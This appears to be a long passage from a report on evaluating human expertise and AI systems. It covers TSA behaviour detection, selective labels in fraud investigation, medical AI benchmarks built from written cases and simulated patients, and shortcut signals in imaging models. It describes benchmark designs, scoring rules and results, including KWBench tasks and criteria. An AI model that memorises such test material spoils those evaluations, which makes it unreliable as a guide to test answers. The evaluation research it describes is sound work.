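The study also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with high-risk passengers. When GAO reanalysed the data, it found 18, but it also found 20 signs that were more common among low-risk passengers. GAO's results are weak evidence against the signs, because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger and GAO itself considered the data too unreliable to settle whether the signs worked. All the passengers in the data had also scored enough points for a referral, so a passenger without sweaty palms must have reached the threshold in some other way, perhaps by showing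 a stronger sign. Among referred passengers, sweaty palms could therefore be more common in the low-risk group even if they were a slight warning sign among passengers in general.

Officers also referred passengers at very different rates, ranging from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work among 2,199 officers at 49 airports. At least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. The airport explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined, so some of it may reflect different passengers, as TSA argued. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed agreed that officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently, and TSA had not tested whether two officers watching the same passenger would give the same points.

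Over those two years, officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals, which led to about 8,700 calls to the police and 365 arrests. Although 99.4% of the referred passengers were not arrested, even an excellent detector of attackers would nearly always be wrong when it flagged someone, because attackers are so rare. More seriously, arrests were the wrong outcome to count. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, warrants and undeclared currency, but terrorism was not a category. TSA seldom learned the results when other agencies investigated its cases, so neither the officers nor their managers could find out whether a suspicion of terrorism had been right.

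### The agency's reply

DHS (2013) rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding. It argued that most of the research GAO cited was about people telling unimportant lies in laboratories, who have little reason to be afraid. SPOT was meant to detect fear and stress in people with a lot at stake, not lying as such. DHS also said that GAO had ignored research on what passengers say, and that the government had its own supporting studies, which it withheld for security reasons.

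The first objection is reasonable, since a student lying about a film is a poor stand-in for a suicide bomber. GAO replied that the reviews it cited included some high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. It also said it had read the unpublished studies DHS gave it. Finally, it said that officers spoke to passengers at length only after selecting them, so research on speech could not justify the selection.

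DHS distinguishes between detecting lies and detecting fear, but even if officers can recognise fear, TSA still has to show that frightened passengers are more likely to be dangerous. Many harmless people are afraid of flying or of missing their flight. DHS cited a 2008 National Research Council report, which found stronger evidence for detecting simple emotions than for detecting deception. But GAO pointed out that the same report found no scientific consensus that any such technique was ready for use against terrorism.

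TSA later shortened the list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in support of them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources contained valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support, which left 28 of the 36 signs with none. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that TSA ended the stand-alone programme early in fiscal year 2018, but that screeners trained in the method still used it, mostly alongside dog teams.

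This evidence is mainly about the list, and officers may not have been following it. A former manager told The Intercept that almost every passenger would show several of the behaviours, and that officers used them to justify stopping anyone they already found suspicious. If so, the officers could have been responding to valid cues missing from the list, to passengers' ethnicity, or to both. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to be sent for further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the original difference to profiling.

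In the United States, GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers. Five said they had seen profiling at their own airport, and 20 said they had not. The referral database did not record race, so GAO could not use it to check for profiling. An AI model trained to reproduce these referrals could learn any prejudice behind them, and an evaluator using the same database could not detect it either.

### What a fraud investigator's hunch is about

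Kahneman and Klein point out that an auditor may be good at one kind of account and poor at spotting fraud. Skill may vary in the same way within fraud investigation, which covers several tasks. An insurance investigator may distrust a claimant because of how he sounded on the telephone, or distrust a claim because the repair bill comes from a garage that closed last year. The evidence on lie detection is a reason to doubt the first kind of hunch, whether or not the investigator has had training, but it doesn't apply to the second, which a colleague can check.

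Conversation can still provide useful evidence. GAO mentions studies from 2012 and 2013 suggesting that unexpected questions may help expose a liar. An investigator can ask a claimant what the weather was like at the time of the accident and compare the answer with the facts, without having to rely on whether the claimant looked nervous.

An AI system that receives only the claim file sees documents such as the repair bill but doesn't hear the claimant speak. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator could ask investigators to note whether each suspicion came from the documents or from the claimant's manner, and then compare how often each kind is right. If suspicions about manner are right no more often than chance, the system loses little by not hearing the call.

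The evaluator also needs to know what a "fraud" label in the records means. It might stand for a conviction, an investigator's conclusion, a claim the insurer refused to pay, or one the claimant withdrew after a few questions. A "not fraud" label is even more ambiguous, because it may mean that an investigator cleared the claim or that nobody looked at it.

### How the record hides a good model

Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases that someone chose to pursue. Suppose that an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its investigators pursue 500 claims and confirm fraud in 100 of them. For simplicity, assume that they reach the right answer on every claim they pursue. The other 100 frauds are then among the 9,500 claims that nobody pursued.

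A new AI model flags 100 claims, all from the 9,500 unpursued claims, and 60 of the 100 are fraudulent. An evaluator who treats every unpursued claim as honest would count all 100 flags as errors.

| | What is true | What the evaluator calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flags that are fraudulent | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| All frauds that the model flags | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
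| Investigators' cases that are fraudulent | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All frauds that the investigators find | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

The model's flags are three times as likely to be right as the investigators' choices, and it found more than half of the frauds they missed, but it scores zero. A second model that flagged only the 100 frauds the investigators had already confirmed would get a perfect score without finding anything new. Leaving out the claims that investigators did not pursue does not help, because the first model flagged none of the 500 they did pursue.

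The investigators are also skilled. One in five of the claims they pursued was fraudulent, compared with about one in 95 of the rest. They still missed half the fraud, and they cannot learn this from their own records.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of AI that predicts heart disease from electrocardiograms. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they suspect of having a disease, nobody knows how many of the others have it.

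Pursued claims can be used to correct for this statistically, by estimating the fraud among unpursued claims that look similar, but only if the two groups really are similar. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors may affect both the decision to select a case and its outcome. An investigator's hunch is such a factor if it rests on private information and is often right.

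For example, suppose that 1,000 claims look identical in the data. Investigators pursue 50 of them because of something they heard on the phone, and 20 prove fraudulent. If they had picked the 50 at random, the evaluator could estimate that 40% of the 1,000 claims, or 400, are fraudulent. If they picked well, the true number could be far lower. With no assumption about their skill, it could be anything from 20 to 970. If the evaluator assumes only that the unpursued claims are no more likely to be fraudulent than the pursued ones, the range narrows to between 20 and 400. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives a range of possible results for some performance measures when the human decision maker may have seen something the algorithm did not.

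### Finding the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to investigate some claims at random. If the insurer checks 500 of the 9,500 unpursued claims, it should find about five frauds. That would double the investigators' work to find one-twentieth as many frauds as they found by choosing cases themselves, and it would put nearly 500 honest customers through an investigation. The estimate of undetected frauds would also be rough, because the sample could easily contain anything from one fraud to ten by chance, which would suggest a total of between 19 and 190.

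Checking the model's flags is cheaper. Investigating a random 50 of its 100 flags would usually give the fraudulent share to within ten percentage points. But this would not reveal the 40 frauds that both the model and the investigators missed, so the insurer still needs a random sample of the other claims to estimate the model's sensitivity. In both samples, investigators should not know why they were given a claim. Otherwise they may search the flagged claims harder, as the SPOT officers may have done with suspicious passengers.

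A second remedy uses records the insurer already has. Some investigators pursue many more claims than others, so more of their cases have known outcomes. Suppose two investigators each receive 2,000 claims at random. The strict one pursues 200 and confirms 32 frauds, while the lenient one pursues 100 and confirms 20. The evaluator has the model rank the strict investigator's 200 cases from most to least suspicious and keeps the first 100. If 26 of these are fraudulent, the strict investigator and the model together have found six more frauds than the lenient investigator did with the same number of cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison for decisions such as bail. There, lenient judges provide more outcomes, because a court can see whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them.

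This requires no new investigations, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Claims must reach investigators more or less at random. SPOT referrals would have failed this condition, since officers at different airports saw different passengers. The strict and lenient investigators must also differ mainly in how readily they pursue claims, not in how well they judge them. The model can choose only among claims that a person already found suspicious, so it gets no credit for noticing what every investigator overlooks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people find very easy to dismiss never appear in the labelled data. If every investigator approves small claims from long-standing customers without investigation, comparing investigators will not show how many of those claims are fraudulent.

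The third remedy is to plant cases with known answers. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns straight away that the threat was not real, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must retrain. Planted images reveal misses without anyone having to search thousands of harmless bags. Another 2017 GAO review found that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and its dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection. This may be because a tester can hide a fake bomb in a suitcase, but an actor cannot easily reproduce the fear of someone carrying a real one.

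Planted cases take up working time and change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common. Planting threats may therefore make screeners better at their jobs, but it also means that their scores don't measure how well they would perform without the planted threats, when they would expect fewer.

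Attempts to get this benefit in other ways have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

The improvement in the study by Becker and colleagues was also specific. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. An insurer has a similar problem if it plants copies of frauds it has already caught, because the copies contain only the cues its investigators know about. A system could find every copy and still miss a new kind of fraud. The insurer could instead pay outsiders to invent false claims without telling them what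 its investigators look for. This would cost more, and they would still be guessing what real fraudsters do.

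## Tests built from written cases and recorded data

Many tests of medical AI consist of written cases. Like a planted fraud, a written case contains only the cues its author thought of. It leaves out much of what a clinician perceived, but it also makes the AI system's task easier, because someone has already done the part of the clinician's job that involves picking out the facts that matter.

### From the bedside to the exam question

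Suppose a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with belly pain because a clot has blocked an artery that supplies his gut. The doctor sees that he has gone grey and cannot lie still. His wife says he once walked on a broken ankle for a week without complaining. His belly is soft when the doctor presses on it, which would normally reassure her, but a man in this much pain ought to flinch. His pulse feels irregular. She also notices an old scar, a swollen knee and a smell of cigarettes, none of which helps her diagnose him.

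She writes in the chart that he has had severe abdominal pain for two hours, that his abdomen is soft and that his pulse is 104 and irregular. The chart already lists gallstones, acid reflux, arthritis, a heart rhythm disorder and a blood thinner that he stopped taking last month. It has nothing about his colour, his restlessness or his wife's remark.

A year later a colleague turns the chart into an exam case. Knowing the diagnosis, the colleague keeps the heart disorder and the blood thinner, which explain the clot, and drops the gallstones and the reflux, which would have suggested something else. The colleague also writes that the pain is "out of proportion to the examination", a phrase that medical students learn as a sign of this condition. The doctor had to reach that conclusion herself from the man's face, his wife's story and the feel of his belly, but readers of the case are given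 it.

The question then asks for the most likely diagnosis. At the bedside, nobody had told the doctor that there was a problem to solve. Her first decision was to move this man ahead of ten other patients.

An AI system that answers "blocked artery" has shown that it knows what the phrase means. It had fewer cues than the doctor but was also given her conclusion, so we can't tell from the score whether its task was harder or easier than hers.

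### One specialist against three chatbots

*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (Kilci, Okyay and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialist with three OpenAI models on about 100 short cases. Three academics in emergency medicine wrote the cases in Turkish. Each case gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, history, vital signs and "significant" physical examination findings, but no laboratory results or scans. The specialist and the models read the same text and named the most likely diagnosis and the best first test. The same academics marked the answers. The specialist diagnosed 92% of cases correctly, GPT-4 97%, and the newer GPT-4o and o3-mini 99% each.

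Although the title refers to physicians, the models were compared with only one, an assistant professor with at least five years' experience. The difference between the specialist and GPT-4o rests on nine cases, eight that only the specialist got wrong and one that only GPT-4o got wrong. It was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Another specialist might have scored 85% or 99%. The specialist chose the right first test 88% of the time, and the models did so 80% to 89% of the time.

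The result shows that these models can name a disease from a competent summary of its signs, but not whether they would have found the signs themselves, since someone else had already examined the patient and decided which findings were significant. It also doesn't show how the specialist would have done with the patient in the room. The academics chose conditions with clear diagnostic criteria, and every case had a diagnosis to find, so the test provides little evidence about ambiguous patients or false alarms.

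A model can also score well on written cases because it writes well. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 20 teaching cases. Two doctors graded how well each answer documented its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors on 28 of 80. However, the model's answers did not include significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses than the doctors' answers did. That comparison used only 18 answers from each, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, much of the model's lead may have come from putting its reasoning into words, which is what experts who rely on tacit knowledge do worst.

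### Making the system ask

A test can restore some of the missing work by making the AI system get the facts out of the patient. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,000 written cases, most of them from US medical licensing questions. In its method, CRAFT-MD, one AI model plays the patient and answers in everyday language. The system under test asks questions until it is confident of a diagnosis, and another model marks the result. Johri said in Harvard Catalyst's *how good are ai clinicians at medical conversations* that written cases often contain "buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process", which the simulated patient is supposed to avoid.

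The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it chose from four diagnoses and when it had to come up with its own.

| What GPT-4 received | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Same conversation, rewritten as a summary | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Each summary puts everything the simulated patient revealed into the form of a written case. With four answer options, the summaries recovered only 4.2 of the 19.3 percentage points that GPT-4 had lost in conversation. Most of the loss therefore came from facts that never came up or that the patient described in vaguer words. Patients probably could not have supplied some of these facts. For example, one written case mentions blisters that stay intact under a light touch but break under firmer pressure, which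 a doctor learns by pressing them.

Removing the options from the full written case lowered GPT-4's score even more, by 33.4 points. As with the fire commanders, a test that supplies the options does not measure the ability to think of them.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so these percentages are poor guides to current systems. But *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop on questions from neurosurgery board examinations.

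Real people are harder to interview than simulated ones. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could help people work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the condition about 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but less than 35% of the time when people described the same scenarios in conversation. The chatbots had the medical knowledge in both settings. Doctors spend years learning to draw out what a patient does not think to mention, and a written case does not test whether a system can do this.

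### Choosing questions and tests

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, also made the system decide which tests to order. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each begin with two or three sentences about the patient. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Each test adds to a running total of costs.

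OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. The researchers then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looked for evidence against the favoured diagnosis while another objected to expensive tests. One version of the panel diagnosed 79.9% correctly at about $2,400 per case, and another 85.5% at about $7,200. One patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795, whereas o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

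The 21 doctors who played averaged 19.9%, at a cost of $2,963. They were generalists facing rare diseases that they would normally refer to a specialist, and the rules barred them from using online sources, including search engines. A hospital considering replacing or assisting its doctors would need to know how they perform with their usual resources. None of the patients was healthy, so the game cannot measure how often a system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

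The gatekeeper is the main limitation for testing tacit knowledge, because the only real findings it can reveal are those the original doctors wrote down. If a player asks for something missing from the case, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic answer that fits the rest. For example, if a player asked whether the man with the blocked artery looked grey, and the published case did not mention his colour, a language model would generate the answer. That answer might be plausible, but it would not be evidence of how the man looked.

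### Ordinary records and live patients

Published cases are chosen to be unusual, so Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also tested a model on ordinary patients, using the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave o1, the full version of the model, the unstructured text available at three points in each patient's visit. Two senior doctors made diagnoses from the same records. Two others graded all the answers without being told which came from a model, and nearly always said they could not tell.

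| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is much better evidence than the prepared cases, because nobody had removed the gallstones and the reflux. At triage, the model led the first doctor by nine patients and the second by 13. By admission, its lead over the first doctor was only two patients. Newer models would probably do better on the same text.

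But neither doctor in the comparison had met the patients, so, like the Maastricht doctors who read simulated records, they had lost any advantage from seeing them. Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that they tested text only, and that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. Aldo Faisal, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, made the same point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*: "no imaging, no ECG, no patient in front of you". Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs help first and where to send them, rather than make an exact diagnosis.

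AMIE, a system Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models, has interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 people chat with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and was its first choice in 56%.

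Blinded doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and better value. The patients were a fairly easy group for a text system, because clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Two people had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss one of these excluded topics rather than the reason recorded in their chart, so a test built from the chart would have used the wrong complaint.

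The 90% may also be too high. The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and its list before the appointment, although some had no chance to read them. In 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on a clinician's judgment, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases, possibly because the clinicians had followed its suggestions or because the complaints were easier. Researchers could separate these explanations by withholding the list from half the clinicians until they had recorded a diagnosis.

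AMIE received no sound or video in this study, so it could ask a patient how bad the pain was but could not hear the patient's voice tighten. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues suggest that software that already listens to consultations and writes the notes could supply recordings for tests that include sound.

### Raw files and an unnamed problem

Even in these tests, the system is asked for a diagnosis, but a fraud investigator who opens a file may not know that anything is wrong. Maloo (2026) tries to reproduce this situation in *KWBench*, a set of 223 tasks from professional work, including acquisitions, contracts, pharmacy and fraud analysis. Most come from real incidents. The system receives raw material such as emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes, and a request for an ordinary piece of work, with no hint about the kind of problem it faces.

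In one task, a company has started paying its developers to find bugs, and the number they find has risen by 316%. The file also shows that, for 67% of the bugs, the developer who found the bug also wrote the faulty code, and that the finds cluster in the last week of each cycle. The developers appear to be creating bugs to collect the reward. None of the 16 models Maloo tested detected this, and all of them praised the scheme.

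Each task normally has 15 yes-or-no criteria, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges them one at a time. Five are mandatory and cover whether the answer recognised the real problem. Failing any of these gives a score of zero. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g is the share of five "good-to-have" criteria that the answer meets and i is the share of five "ideal" ones. An answer that meets the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have and two of the ideal would score 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78.

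The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9%). GPT-5.4 did so on 47 of 223 (21.1%). Only 26 tasks were common to both. On the tasks that Opus failed, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so its answers were often thorough but addressed the wrong problem. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not show the best that current models can do.

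The all-or-nothing rule makes the scores look worse than the answers were. A model with an independent 77% chance of meeting each of five mandatory criteria would pass only 27% of tasks. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reports that Opus missed exactly one mandatory criterion on 55 tasks. Allowing one miss would have raised its pass rate to 53%. The rule also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of the mandatory points that an answer made, a perfect answer would fail almost a quarter of the time.

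Maloo defends the rule by arguing that some mistakes ruin a piece of work, however good the rest is. That is true of the bug scheme, but nobody knows how often human experts would meet all five criteria. Practitioners checked that the tasks were realistic, but no experts took the test. Maloo also has not yet run the same tasks with a hint about the kind of problem. If hints raised the scores sharply, that would be good evidence that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

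KWBench tests whether a system can notice something unprompted, which few written tests do. It does not test cues that experts cannot articulate, because its criteria come from interviews in which practitioners explained what they would notice, and Maloo made sure that the file contained every fact needed. The practitioners' suspicions may also be wrong. One task treats two referees' failure to reply about a job candidate as a deliberate warning, and a system that answered that they might be busy would score zero. Without knowing how such candidates turned out, an evaluator cannot tell whether the system missed a real cue or avoided a prejudice.

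### Signals that no expert would use

Recorded data can also contain cues unrelated to the judgment being tested. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. A network identified which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers staff use to show left and right. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Ranking the images by hospital system alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.86, without any information about the patient's lungs. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on their images but only 0.82 at a third hospital.

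Written tests can also contain unintended clues like the metal marker. Maloo found that a file for a fraud task listed the suspicious patterns already sorted into high and low confidence, and replaced it with the raw transactions. Other files gave away the answer through a conspicuous line or a word such as "notably", so Maloo rewrote these to match the surrounding text. In early trials of their diagnosis game, Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper reply "Not Available" when a test was missing from the case. Players could infer that the original doctors had not ordered the test, and that they themselves were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues then had the gatekeeper invent results instead, and doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that gave away the diagnosis.

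A model may also have seen the case during training. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on journal cases published before and after its training data ended. It was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were newer, so the check could easily have missed a real drop of ten points or more. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing their system, which did about as well on those cases as on the rest.

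A metal marker is easy to rule out as a sign of pneumonia, but a model's cues are harder to check when experts cannot list their own. Suppose a model detects breast cancer, and radiologists seem to respond to a fine texture that they cannot describe. The model may have found the same texture, or it may have learned the grain of one scanner, if the clinic that sees most of the cancers uses that scanner. Both would look like faint texture across the whole image.

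Evaluators can still list what should not matter, such as the hospital, the scanner, the date and the author of the notes. They can then test for each in several ways:

- They can give the model only the parts that should be useless, such as the edges of an X-ray or the wording of a question without its case. If it beats guessing, the answer is leaking from somewhere.
- They can calculate the AUC only from pairs of patients at the same hospital. A model that had learned nothing except the hospital would fall from 0.86 to 0.5.
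- They can move a marker from one image to another, or rewrite a note in another doctor's style, and see whether the answer changes.
- They can test the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A drop is a warning, though the new patients may simply be harder to diagnose.

These tests can catch only the signals that someone thought to list, except for the test at a new hospital, which may expose others. A model can pass them all and still rely on a signal that nobody suspects.

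Some signals are harder to classify because they come from experts' own judgment. CONCERN, for example, treats frequent observations as a sign that nurses are worried, so it relies on their intuition. Such a model would be useful as long as nurses kept doing their rounds, but if the hospital cut the rounds because the model seemed to detect deterioration so well, the model would lose the information that made it accurate.

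## Statistical tests for information the data lack

CONCERN works because nurses' behaviour carries information about patients that the rest of the record lacks. Evaluators can test whether other experts' decisions also carry information missing from the data, even when nobody knows what the experts noticed. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test whether experts add anything that no algorithm could extract from the data it receives. The evaluator needs the data, the expert's decision and the outcome for each case.

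### What it means for a decision to add nothing

An expert's decisions are evidence of information the data lack only if they predict outcomes among patients whose data are the same. Predicting outcomes across all patients is not enough, because a nurse who worries about every patient with a fast pulse will often be right, and so will a program that reads the pulse.

Suppose 200 patients have identical charts, 40 of them (20%) deteriorate, and a nurse worries about 50 of the 200. If her worry adds nothing to the chart, about 20% of those 50 and about 20% of the other 150 will deteriorate. If instead 25 of the 50 and only 15 of the 150 deteriorate, she has picked up something that is not in the chart.

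When the decision adds nothing in any group of this kind, statisticians call the decision and the outcome **conditionally independent** given the data. If X stands for the data, Ŷ for the expert's decision and Y for the outcome, this means that

P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X), or Y ⊥ Ŷ | X for short.

The null hypothesis is that once we know the data, also knowing the expert's decision does not change the probability of the outcome. The lens model's C term can be used for a similar test, but it can be positive merely because the expert combined the listed cues in a way that a weighted sum misses. Comparing cases with the same data avoids this problem.

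Comparing the accuracy of an expert and an algorithm does not show whether the expert uses information the data lack. The expert may be more accurate only because the algorithm uses the data badly or, as the lens model showed, may be less accurate despite having information the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues simulate the second case, with an outcome that is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and some noise. The algorithm receives only X but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both X and U, but registers only whether each is above or below zero, and also makes random errors. The algorithm's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) is 1.33. The expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after rescaling the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as well as possible. The expert is less accurate, but only the expert's predictions contain information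 about U.

### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues' procedure, ExpertTest, looks for such information as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose data are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in the real record.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two decisions, leaving the data and outcomes where they are.
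4. Count the errors in this shuffled record.
5. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000, and find the share of shuffled records with fewer errors than the real one, counting a tie as half.

If the expert used only the data, chance determined which case in a pair got which decision, and the real record should look like a typical shuffled one. If hardly any shuffled record does as well as the real one, the expert was telling apart cases that look the same in the data. The share from the last step serves as the p-value, the probability of a record at least this good if the expert used only the data.

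In the simulation, ExpertTest detected the expert's knowledge of U in 94% of runs. When the researchers matched cases on U as well as X, so that the expert had no private information left, the test raised a false alarm in 3% of runs.

### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues then used ExpertTest on physicians' decisions to admit or send home 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by combining nine items: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools, or fainted with the bleed.

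The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions |
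|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

According to guidelines, physicians can safely send home patients who score 0 or 1. Following that rule would have avoided some unnecessary admissions while missing very few patients, so the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The last rule would have made the most correct decisions but sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

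The physicians seem to have used information beyond the nine items, although this table alone might suggest they had nothing to add. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made the record worse in 42 pairs, where the physicians admitted the patient who had an adverse outcome and sent home the one who did not. It would have made the record better in only 2 pairs, where they did the reverse. The other 956 pairs do not affect the result, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome.

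The result for the closest 100 pairs can be checked by hand. Only six of those pairs affect it, and the physicians got five right and one wrong. In a shuffled record, each of the six is independently right or wrong with equal probability. The shuffled record scores better than the physicians only if all six are right, which has a probability of 1/64. It ties with them if exactly five are right, which can happen in six ways and has a probability of 6/64. Counting ties as half gives 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625. Alur and colleagues report 0.061, which they estimated from 1,000 random shuffles.

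That is weak evidence, but 42 out of 44 is much stronger. The probability of getting at least 42 heads in 44 tosses is about one in 18 billion. The published figure is "<.001" because a probability much smaller than that cannot be estimated from 1,000 shuffles.

No algorithm restricted to the nine items could have told these patients apart. But nine items are little information, and Alur and colleagues point out that the score ignores blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician who asked about them, or read about them in the chart, would do well on the test without any tacit knowledge. The evaluator can check this explanation by also matching patients on blood thinner use. If the physicians' advantage then disappears, it came from knowing which patients took blood thinners.

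The test also cannot measure how well an expert uses the recorded data. A physician who weighed the nine items perfectly but noticed nothing else would add no information by this standard.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Even 42 against 2 does not prove that the physicians had information the data lack, because ExpertTest assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes. Admission could easily affect whether the hospital records an adverse outcome.

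Suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit. The admitted patient has a 40% chance of receiving treatment to stop the bleeding. Many of the same bleeds would have stopped without treatment, so the patient sent home has only a 10% chance of coming back. If treatment and return both count as adverse outcomes, the admitted patient alone has one in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs, and the patient sent home alone has one in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. The physician would seem to be right six times as often as wrong, despite choosing at random.

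The real ratio was 21 to 1, so this effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole ratio. Alur and colleagues also have a partial answer. A specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs treatment, and the researchers could see whether patients who went home came back. But the specialist can treat only patients who are in the hospital, and the data did not include visits to other hospital systems. Both limitations make the physicians look better informed. A fairer outcome would be one the hospital measured in every patient, admitted or not, such as the blood count two days later.

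Differences between the three hospitals could also explain the result, because the pairing ignored which one a patient went to. If one hospital had sicker patients and admitted a larger share of them, admission decisions would predict outcomes even if no physician had noticed anything about an individual patient. Matching only patients from the same hospital would rule this out.

### Cases that look the same to a whole class of models

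Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding data and found that 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical items, most with only a handful of people. These groups are enough to show that physicians add something on average, but they are too small to show which patients they add it for.

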